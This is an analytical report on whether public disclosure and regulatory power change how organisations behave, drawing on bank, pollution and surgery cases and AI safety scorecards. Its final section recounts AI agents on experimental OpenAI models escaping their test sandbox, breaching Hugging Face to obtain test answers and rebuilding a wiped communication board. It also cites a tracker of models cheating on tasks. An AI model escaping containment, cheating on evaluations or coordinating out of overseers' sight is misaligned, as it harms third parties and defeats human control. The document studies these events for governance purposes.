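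Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that, by the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos, who are both members of the Board, want AI companies to set up similar bodies, with irrevocable funding and members whom the company cannot dismiss without cause. The company would have to respond publicly to recommendations as well as decisions.

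The 75% is close to the NTSB's acceptance rate, which suggests that advice can influence a company as well as a government department. But the figure includes partial adoption, and an adviser may learn to recommend what the company is likely to accept. Meta's binding commitment also costs it little, because restoring one video costs almost nothing. Delaying a frontier model by a day could cost a developer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so Meta's record is weak evidence of whether an AI company would obey an outside body that told it to stop a launch.

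### When the decision-maker can ignore the finding

An acceptance rate of 80% sounds reassuring, but its value depends on which findings the decision-maker ignores. In the earlier worked example, a test raised an alarm for 114 of every 1,000 models, and 16 of those 114 were dangerous. Suppose that an institute ran the test and a regulator halted 91 of the 114, or about 80%. With the same costs as before, the average loss to society could vary widely:

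| Alarms that the regulator ignores | Dangerous models released per 1,000 | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| 23 false alarms | 4 | 6.7 |
| 23 alarms at random | about 7 | 10.0 |
| All 16 true alarms and 7 false ones | 20 | 22.7 |

If the regulator's mistakes are random, separation achieves most of what a perfectly reliable supervisor would, since acting on every alarm gives a loss of 7.4. In the worst case, the regulator delays harmless models and releases all the dangerous ones, which is worse than having no test, where the loss is 20.

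A decision-maker is likely to reject advice most often when following it would be most expensive, and a powerful model may be both more dangerous and more profitable than a weak one. Even a public agency can have mixed motives. When the FAA refused to require fire equipment in cargo holds, it had a legal duty to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote a few months after the ValuJet crash.

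A developer deciding about its own model has a stronger conflict of interest than a regulator does. In the worked example, a duty to publish its reasons would make the developer hold back a model after an alarm only if the publicity harmed it by more than 23 units. A regulator does not lose sales when it halts a model, so the same duty should work better on a regulator than on a developer.

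## Whether publication alone changes what companies do

Supporters of disclosure expect customers, investors and staff to put pressure on a developer once they know how safely it works, the action cycle that Fung and colleagues describe. Supporters of stronger powers expect the developer to ignore a bad finding whenever it gains by doing so. In the earlier worked example, the developer would hold back the model only if bad publicity after an alarm would lose it more than 23 units. Nobody knows how much an AI company loses from such publicity, but researchers have measured the effects of publicity on employers, mayors and surgeons, and found that it can help a great deal, do nothing or make things worse.

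### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that broke safety rules. It issued one whenever the fine reached $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. The cutoff created something close to an experiment, because a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the larger fine.

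In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff to study how other workplaces reacted to a press release. They complied much better with the rules and had fewer injuries afterward. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, reports a 73% improvement at the other workplaces.

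Johnson could observe compliance only where OSHA inspected, and a press release might have affected which workplaces OSHA chose. The study's online appendix sets out this problem formally. The evidence suggests that employers improved because they feared a costly reaction from their workers. If so, the effect could be smaller where workers are poorly organised or never see the news. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association mentions the decline of unions and local newspapers as possible reasons for a weaker effect in future.

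Johnson's study measured what publicity adds to a penalty, not the effect of publicity alone, because OSHA had penalised the workplaces on both sides of the cutoff and every press release announced a fine. A manager who read about a neighbour's fine learned that violations can become public, but also that OSHA was inspecting and fining similar firms. In slides from 2022, Johnson gives both as reasons to publicise violations.

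The figure of 210 inspections would not apply to AI. One press release could influence many employers that OSHA had no time to visit, whereas there are so few frontier developers that an overseer could inspect all of them. The study is more useful as a guide to what an overseer should publish. OSHA named the company and described what it had done wrong. California will publish anonymised totals of AI incidents, so workers and customers won't learn from them which developer to avoid.

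### Corrupt mayors and uninterested voters

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities spent federal money. It published the findings and gave them to the media. Some towns were audited before the 2004 local elections and others afterwards. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) uses this difference in timing to compare mayors with similar levels of reported corruption, based on whether voters knew about it when they voted.

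In a 2007 working paper, Ferraz and Finan estimated that publicly released corruption audits in Brazil reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more in places with a local radio station. At that rate, a mayor's chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 40%. The sample covered 373 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*. The study measured election results, so it shows that voters removed some mayors but not that the remaining ones became more honest.

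Later experiments were much less encouraging. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on seven randomised trials planned in six countries, of which six were completed, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. The research teams registered their joint analysis before seeing any data and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. In the two months before an election, they sent individual voters leaflets, text messages or videos with facts about their politicians' performance, such as irregular spending, and compared each politician with others.

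The information made almost no difference across 24,007 observations. Voters who learned that a politician was worse than they had thought became 0.36 percentage points more likely to support that politician or party (95% confidence interval −2.80 to 3.51). Good news raised support by 0.62 points (−1.95 to 3.19). The trials had a good chance of detecting an effect if about five in every hundred voters had changed their vote. Fewer than 1% of 18,886 variants of the analysis produced a significant effect on vote choice.

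Voters had plenty to learn, since their earlier opinions bore almost no relation to how politicians had performed. But on average the information didn't change what they thought of a politician's honesty or effort. Whether they considered the source credible also made no difference.

These results conflict with the Brazilian study less than they seem to. A few percentage points can decide a close election, so a small change in votes could cause a larger change in the chance of winning. Also, when a radio station reports an audit, people know that their neighbours have heard it too, whereas the trials informed voters privately. Three of the teams also informed voters publicly. Across those three trials, good news delivered this way increased support, though one trial accounted for most of the effect, and bad news still had no effect. Public delivery may therefore make good news more effective,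 but the trials give little reason to think that it makes bad news more damaging.

Publishing the facts wasn't enough, even though the voters had an alternative candidate, the politicians needed their votes, and the researchers had made the facts easy to understand. This is a warning about safety reports that AI companies post on their websites and few people read.

### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

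New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Patients could use these "report cards" to find a better surgeon, and surgeons had a reason to improve. But surgeons could also improve their figures by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Eighty are moderately ill and have a 1% risk of dying after surgery, while 20 are severely ill and have a 10% risk. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 2.8 patients die on average, a death rate of 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the severely ill, the published rate falls to 1%, but if 20% of those turned away die without the operation, total deaths rise to 4.8. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but only for characteristics in their data, and a surgeon usually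 knows more about a patient than the data include.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested whether this happened. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for nearly all elderly Americans who had a heart attack or bypass surgery to compare trends in the two states with those elsewhere. They followed heart attack patients as well as surgical patients because surgeons can affect who has surgery, by refusing to operate, but not who has a heart attack.

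The report cards worked partly as supporters had hoped. Patients became better matched to hospitals, and more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. But surgeons also became more selective. Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those in other states, judging by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients did not become healthier. Surgeons in the two states performed more bypass operations, and the whole increase was among less severely ill patients. Patients also waited longer for treatment.

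Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Earlier studies, mostly of New York, had found large improvements in care, but they counted only the patients who received surgery. Dranove and colleagues studied only a short period, and hospitals may take years to improve. Some other change in the two states may also have caused part of the difference.

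In a separate survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

An AI developer could improve its published record without making its models safer. If an overseer ranked companies by how few incidents they reported, a company could move up the ranking by monitoring its models less closely. If the ranking depended on tests of public models, a developer could neglect the models it uses internally, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. An overseer can reduce this problem by counting what a developer failed to test as well as what it found.

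### How AI companies' scores have moved

Publicity seems to work best when people can understand the measure, have a real alternative, and can hurt the organisation by switching to that alternative. In Johnson's study, a public penalty also backed the publicity. Two regular scorecards of AI developers give some idea of whether these conditions hold for AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators of their safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of seven experts to give the grades. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, including their training data, their safety tests and how people use their models.

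| Company | Safety grade, December 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | −5 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | −14 |
| Google (DeepMind) | C | C | −6 |
| Meta | D | D+ | −29 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | First scored in 2025 |
| xAI | D | F | First scored in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | First scored in 2025 |
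| Mistral | Not graded | F | −37 |

Only Meta's safety grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. It is unclear whether OpenAI's really fell, because the institute lists its score of 2.28 as a C in the table but a C+ in the accompanying text. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military work, so a company could get a lower grade without behaving worse.

The longer trend is better for the leading companies, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all improving since the first edition in 2024. In that edition, Anthropic received a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies received a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

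However, the companies retreated on one of their most important promises. The July index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The prospect of a bad grade evidently did not stop the companies from retreating.

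Over the same period, these four companies and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The timing suggests that the law influenced them more than the grades did, although they may have had other reasons.

The Transparency Index provides better evidence that a scorecard can change what a company does. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and every company scored in both years published something new. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The improvement was in disclosure, though, and a company can describe its safety tests more fully without making its models safer.

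The improvement didn't last. In 2025 the average fell to just under 41, and the number of companies submitting reports dropped from 14 to seven. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Stricter criteria explain some of the decline, since only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. But some companies also withdrew information they had once published. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it had used for training.

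### Whether customers, investors or staff have responded

Neither scorecard measures whether customers changed supplier or investors sold their shares. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose far more than the others, and earn about five times as many points for information about how they build their models. Corporate buyers may insist on this information, but four companies are a tiny sample, and one of them, IBM, scored 95. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company chooses to value transparency. On many of the topics where companies disclose least, the researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

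The largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If so, publicity might discourage the worst practices without encouraging any of them to do much better than its rivals.

The safety letter grades aren't much help in choosing a model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The grades combine test results with judgements about governance and public statements, and a company can gain credit for answering the institute's survey. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, so a developer that describes its practices generously may get a better grade than it deserves.

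A newer measure may be more useful to buyers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave when they work as agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between the models, with open-weight models (those anyone can download) doing worst. In the tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Businesses can easily understand these figures and have a selfish reason to avoid agents that cheat. Customer pressure therefore seems more likely to reduce cheating than to prevent misuse that would mainly harm strangers. However, developers could train their models to behave well in the tracker's 25 scenarios without fixing the problem elsewhere.

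Customers concerned about catastrophic risks have no very safe company to choose. No company scored above D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future AI.

Staff might have more influence than customers. Employers in Johnson's study seem to have worried most about how their own workers would react, and frontier developers depend on researchers who could find work elsewhere. But those researchers need to be able to speak freely. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and it criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids disparaging the company. Workers at a dangerous factory also have a more immediate reason to object than AI researchers do, because they may get hurt themselves.

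The AI scorecards also lack the penalty that accompanied OSHA's press releases, so a failing grade costs a developer no money directly. Outsiders can ask officials to enforce a safety law, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did in its complaint about OpenAI, but a complaint puts less pressure on a developer than a fine. An overseer that did fine a developer could copy OSHA at little expense by naming the company, explaining the violation and sending the announcement to the people whose reaction the company fears. The announcement might affect a very rich developer more than the fine itself.

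Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of published safety information on a frontier developer. This would be hard because there are few companies to compare, they all see each other's results, and new laws and rival models arrive at the same time. Overseers could make the question easier to study by publishing audit findings in a random order, as Brazil did, and recording how quickly each developer fixed its faults and whether it lost customers or staff. With about a dozen developers, such a study could detect only a large effect.

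## Why regulators with the facts and the power often fail to act

An overseer with legal power can be a remedy when publicity is too weak to change what a developer does, but that power reduces risk only when the overseer uses it. In the earlier worked example, a supervisor who acted on half of the alarms lost half the benefit of the test. An experiment with factory inspections in India and the collapse of two banks give some idea of how reliably real regulators act and why they hold back.

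### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates industry in a heavily polluted state in western India. It can close a plant, cut off its utilities or force it to install equipment to clean its emissions. But the Board has few qualified inspectors, and it visited many plants less often than the rules required.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what would happen if the Board inspected more. From 960 highly polluting plants in three districts, they randomly chose 481 for extra inspections and left the other 479 on the usual schedule. Each chosen plant was to get an inspection in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The Board's own engineers and scientists made the visits.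 The rate of inspection roughly doubled.

The inspectors found more violations. A 2014 working paper on the experiment reports that the Board was more than twice as likely to cite these plants for breaking pollution standards, but no more likely to impose a costly penalty on them. Pollution fell only slightly, and the drop came mainly from plants that moved from just above the legal limit to just below it. Nearly all the plants already had the cleaning equipment, and it worked well when it was run, but many operators apparently didn't think running it was worth the cost.

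The Board reserved its harsh penalties for the worst polluters, and the extra visits didn't find more of them. Both groups had the same number of plants with readings at five or ten times the limit. According to the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, an average plant would have escaped punishment "even if the regulator inspected it every day".

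The Board already had a fair idea of which plants polluted most. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year, and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Suppose that five plants in every hundred are extreme polluters and the Board is already watching all of them. If it makes 100 more inspections at random, about 95 will be at plants that it won't punish whatever the inspectors find, and it will learn little from the other five.

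Duflo and colleagues concluded that inspectors' discretion was valuable. In their simulations, inspecting plants the Board chose reduced pollution three times as much as inspecting the same number chosen at random. This figure depends on their model of how plants respond, because the experiment had no group that received extra targeted inspections. They also found that the Board had poor information even with discretion, because a couple of half-hour visits reveal little about what a plant emits over a year.

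Better information would help, but perhaps only if the law changed too. Monitors that continuously send readings to the regulator were becoming available, but the pollution limits referred to the older method of testing in person, so it was unclear whether the Board could punish a plant based on a monitor's readings. The researchers also wanted milder, more certain penalties, such as a tax on emissions. They compared the existing system to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred.

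### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

The Gujarat inspectors saw each plant only briefly. American bank supervisors have the continuing access that Wills and Bennett want for AI, and they used it to collect a great deal of evidence about Silicon Valley Bank.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day. The estimated loss to the federal deposit insurance fund was $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

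The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published its own review that April. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices that a bank must fix something. That was about three times as many as similar banks had. Twelve of the 31 were of the more serious type that requires immediate attention, and 15 had been open for more than a year.

The number of findings overstates how well informed the supervisors were. More than a dozen were about computer systems and data security, and only one was about interest rate risk, which was central to the bank's collapse. The table shows how the main evidence built up.

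| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Weaknesses in managing interest rate risk | Gave advice, but issued no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in planning for a loss of deposits | Issued six findings; considered a downgrade and postponed it |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk management and internal audit | Issued three findings requiring immediate attention |
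| August 2022 | Governance below standard | Made the first downgrade since 2017; planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest rate risk | Issued one finding; planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Net client outflows of $49 billion since January | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| February 2023 | "Significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Fed's governing board |
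| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails | The enforcement agreement is still a draft |

The supervisors also missed the importance of some of the problems they saw. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of deposits. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", although the shortfall broke a Fed regulation and should have led to an order to fix it immediately.

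### Why the supervisors waited

In late 2021 the team supervising the bank considered rating its governance deficient. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they didn't yet have enough support for a downgrade, because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. The downgrade came in August 2022.

Staff told the Fed's reviewers that the burden of proof had shifted from banks to supervisors. Since 2018 they had felt pressure to make supervision less burdensome and to collect more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

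Too many bodies also had a say in the decision. The 2022 agreement needed input from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, two divisions of the Fed's board and the California regulator. They spent more than seven months on it, partly because they kept considering whether the next examination would add something. The agreement would have been informal, which is one of the milder forms of enforcement.

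Staffing explains some of the earlier delay. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew. After the bank passed $100 billion in assets, the Fed expanded the team from about eight people to a planned 20, and 15 were in place by December 2022. The larger team found problems much faster, but getting them fixed took nearly as long as before.

Nobody above the supervisors seems to have noticed a problem with their work. Board staff grade each regional bank's supervision every year, and in 2022 they rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the Silicon Valley Bank team in particular.

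The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own conduct in under seven weeks and with hindsight, as its preface partly acknowledges. The Fed blamed looser regulation after 2018, but the American Action Forum, a think tank, disputes this and points to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises. That disagreement is about why the bank became so weak, and it doesn't affect the dates on the findings or the fact that the agreement never reached the bank. The inspector general separately found that examiners should have looked more closely at how rising rates were affecting the bank's bonds.

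### Credit Suisse and the missing middle power

The Swiss regulator FINMA was more willing to confront Credit Suisse, but the bank still collapsed. From 2012 until UBS took over the bank in March 2023, FINMA opened 43 preliminary investigations into Credit Suisse, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal charges and brought 11 enforcement proceedings, according to Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*. RTÉ reports that FINMA also carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022. It identified 382 points requiring action and judged the risk high or critical in 113 of them.

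FINMA maintains that it exhausted its options, and it has asked for the power to impose fines, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the strongest power it left unused. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry took a middle position in December 2024. According to FINMA (2024), the inquiry judged its enforcement lawful and mostly appropriate, but found that enforcement proceedings reached their limits when the bank's leaders were unwilling to cooperate.

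Both accounts are plausible. Closing a bank of that size is so drastic that a regulator will put it off, and FINMA had fewer options in the meantime because it could not impose fines. Braithwaite warned about this gap in the enforcement pyramid. The Gujarat Board had a similar problem, since it could shut a plant but had no modest penalty for an ordinary violation.

FINMA's measurements were also misleading. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements, but those reserves still couldn't contain the loss of confidence. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning (its plans for an orderly failure) only months before the rescue.

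### How officials use performance data

Research on public management helps explain why an organisation can collect a lot of information without changing much. The public administration scholar Donald Moynihan distinguishes four ways officials use performance data. Purposeful use means improving decisions. Political use means defending a record or asking for more money or authority. Passive use means completing the required paperwork and doing nothing else, and perverse use means improving the figures at the expense of the real goal.

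All four kinds of use appear in the bank cases. The Fed's August 2022 downgrade was purposeful, though late. FINMA used its 108 reviews and 382 action points politically, as evidence that it had done all it could and needed stronger powers. Silicon Valley Bank's directors often used supervisory findings passively, treating them as a compliance exercise. The bank's managers used information perversely in April 2022. The bank had exceeded its own limit on interest rate risk, and they changed the model's assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk.

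In *Drivers of Performance Information Use* (2015), Alexander Kroll reviewed research on what makes purposeful use more common. The better-supported factors include well-developed measures, clear goals, support from leaders, staff who can analyse the data, and the involvement of outside stakeholders. Much of this research relies on managers' own accounts of how they use data, so it may overstate how often data changes a decision. Still, the Fed's experience closely fits two of the factors, support from leaders and clear goals. Its supervisors had analysts and plenty of data, but they doubted that leaders would back them and were trying to keep banks safe while also reducing the burden on them.

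### Which explanations fit

In *Predicting Public Sector Accountability* (2015), Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc proposed the term "forum drift" for an overseer's neglect of its role, such as failing to ask questions, read reports or respond to them. They pointed out that this happens often, whereas principal-agent theory leads scholars to expect that the organisation under scrutiny will try to escape it. The fall in the Fed's supervisory hours before 2021 fits their description. Its later conduct fits less well, because a larger team was working hard and issuing findings until weeks before the failure. The Gujarat Board fits only partly, because it neglected many plants but pursued the worst. The concept also mainly describes what overseers do, without explaining why.

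One possible reason is regulators' concern for their reputation. Busuioc and Martin Lodge argue that overseers put their effort into the tasks that their audiences value. The Fed's reluctance to overturn a recent rating is some evidence for this, since a quick downgrade would have suggested that colleagues had made a mistake. The Gujarat study didn't measure inspectors' concern for their reputation.

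The evidence for capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The Board inspected the biggest polluters most and punished them hardest, whereas a regulator they had captured would have left them alone. A separate experiment in Gujarat did find that private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid, reported false readings. The Fed found no evidence of unethical behaviour by its supervisors, but they may still have absorbed the industry's view that supervision is excessive. The pressure to reduce burdens is consistent with this milder form of capture.

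Overload was part of the problem in both cases, but extra capacity alone didn't solve it in either. Doubling inspections in Gujarat barely reduced pollution when the sites were chosen at random. At Silicon Valley Bank, a shortage of supervisors probably delayed the discovery of problems, but by 2022 the slowest step was deciding what to do about them.

Fear of a false alarm is the best explanation of the Fed's delay. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, highlights the passage in the Fed's review about supervisors feeling they needed "ironclad" assessments. An official who acts too early immediately faces an angry bank and sceptical superiors, while one who waits may never be criticised, because most weak banks survive.

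In the worked example, halting a flagged model would be better for society even though about six alarms in seven were false. But an official who cared only about avoiding blame would halt it only if the blame for missing a dangerous model were more than about six times the blame for stopping a safe one. If there were only an even chance that anyone would trace a disaster back to the official, the ratio would have to exceed 12.

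The evidence for this motive in Gujarat is weaker. Punishing only extreme polluters would protect inspectors from accusations of unfairness, but it would also make sense for a Board that could manage only a few closures. The severity of the penalties is enough to explain why they were rare.

Two other causes are usually underrated. At the Fed, several offices had to agree before anyone could escalate, so each could delay the decision and none was clearly responsible for it. The supervisors also partly misunderstood the danger. They had plenty of facts but for years treated the bank's interest rate risk as minor.

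### What this means for access and for legal power

These cases are strong evidence that access alone is not enough. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI would have roughly the same access and regular contact with staff as the Fed's team, but not its power to issue formal findings or downgrade the company. Even with that power, the Fed's team couldn't get the bank to fix its main weaknesses in time. More testing may not help much either if the extra results all fall below the level at which anyone acts, as they did in Gujarat.

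These cases are equally good evidence that legal power is not enough. The Gujarat Board could close plants, and the Fed could have escalated months earlier. The EU AI Office has a better range of powers than FINMA had, since it can fine a developer as well as withdraw a model. But its evaluation unit is small, and restricting a popular model would meet at least as much resistance as downgrading a bank.

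The cases also suggest a compromise on how much discretion overseers should have. Gujarat is good evidence for letting them choose where to look, but Silicon Valley Bank is evidence against letting them decide case by case when they have seen enough to act. The Fed calculated that under the stricter rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of its required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Such a shortfall would have required the bank to act without waiting for supervisors to agree on how to characterize it, much as automatic rules already do when a bank's capital falls too low. The Fed adds that the bank might have limited its size to avoid the stricter rules.

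Two bank failures can't show how often supervision fails. Investigators write reports on banks that collapse but not on banks that fix their problems after a warning, and supervisors' files on those banks usually stay secret. The Gujarat experiment avoids this bias because it covered ordinary plants, but it concerns routine pollution that inspectors could measure. An AI overseer would more often have to act on a danger before anyone has seen it cause harm, which gives a nervous official even more reason to wait.

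## What followed when safety problems at AI developers became known

Frontier AI developers don't have the long regulatory records that banks and polluting factories do. But in 2026 outsiders could follow a few safety problems at one developer, OpenAI, from the early warnings to the official response or the lack of one. The events include a breach by OpenAI's AI agents, California's lawsuit over it, two complaints that the company broke SB 53, and the company's decision not to release a model.

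### OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got around the controls on the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities. In July they broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

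The table shows how knowledge of the problem spread and what people did with it.

| When | Who learned what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests | Executives wanted the tests to go ahead quickly |
| May | Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic | They did not understand its wider significance |
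| Early July | Agents compromised an internal storage service and caused an outage | Testing continued or restarted |
| July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and an audit showed what the May traffic had meant | OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July |
| August | State attorneys general learned of the breach | A group of them demanded answers, and Alabama issued a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report | It announced new controls |
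| September | A UN scientific panel published a brief, and the New York Times reported the employees' warnings | California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena |
| 16 November | OpenAI had by now told investigators of more than 80 losses of control | California sued |

The employees' warnings reached people who could have stopped the tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the New York Times investigation, whose reporters saw the emails. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models would be released on time. The employees said no extra security followed. However, they seem to have warned about poor monitoring in general, not about agents escaping. Executives at a large company probably receive many general warnings, and it is easier to identify the right one in hindsight.

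The May traffic was a much more specific sign, but the engineers missed it. OpenAI also repaired some of the damage without removing the cause. At one point it rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they used to communicate. The agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting, according to the UN panel's brief, as summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. An outside evaluator reading the same logs might have made the connection sooner, but only if asked to examine training and testing as well as finished models.

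Accounts differ on when OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it "detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated". California alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Staff already had suspicions on 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain. These accounts may describe different moments, but the public cannot tell without seeing the internal records.

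### How officials and other companies responded to the breach

California's SB 53 did little to bring the breach to officials' attention. State officials said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The breach injured nobody, and the law mostly covers actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

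Officials resorted to general powers. In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August, just over a month after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On the same day the EU AI Office sent its first requests for information to model providers in general.

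The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up to advise governments, has no power over companies. In its brief of 21 September, the panel called the incident an early warning of one route to losing human control and concluded that stopping it gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. No government had a duty to reply. The US government's main response, eight days later, was the voluntary White House accord.

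OpenAI changed its practices before any official ordered it to. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a central process for handling incidents. It also wrote that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the agents' activity as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI already had a way to catch the breach but was not using it in these tests. The company had deliberately disabled some safeguards to measure the models' true capabilities.

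OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Nobody appears to have ordered the search. This is probably the best example so far of disclosure helping AI companies to learn, but the lesson was unusually easy to apply because Anthropic could look for the same problem in records it already held.

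Pressure from investors is harder to find. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu also cites a report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it evidently didn't expect the breach to drive investors away.

### The Midas Project's complaints under SB 53

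The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its complaints without inside access. It compared what OpenAI had promised with what OpenAI published, which is how supporters of SB 53 hoped outsiders would use the law.

In its first complaint, in February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without keeping the company's own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made legally binding the month before. Altman had said the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the accusation, and Nolan (2026) noted that the case could become the first test of the law.

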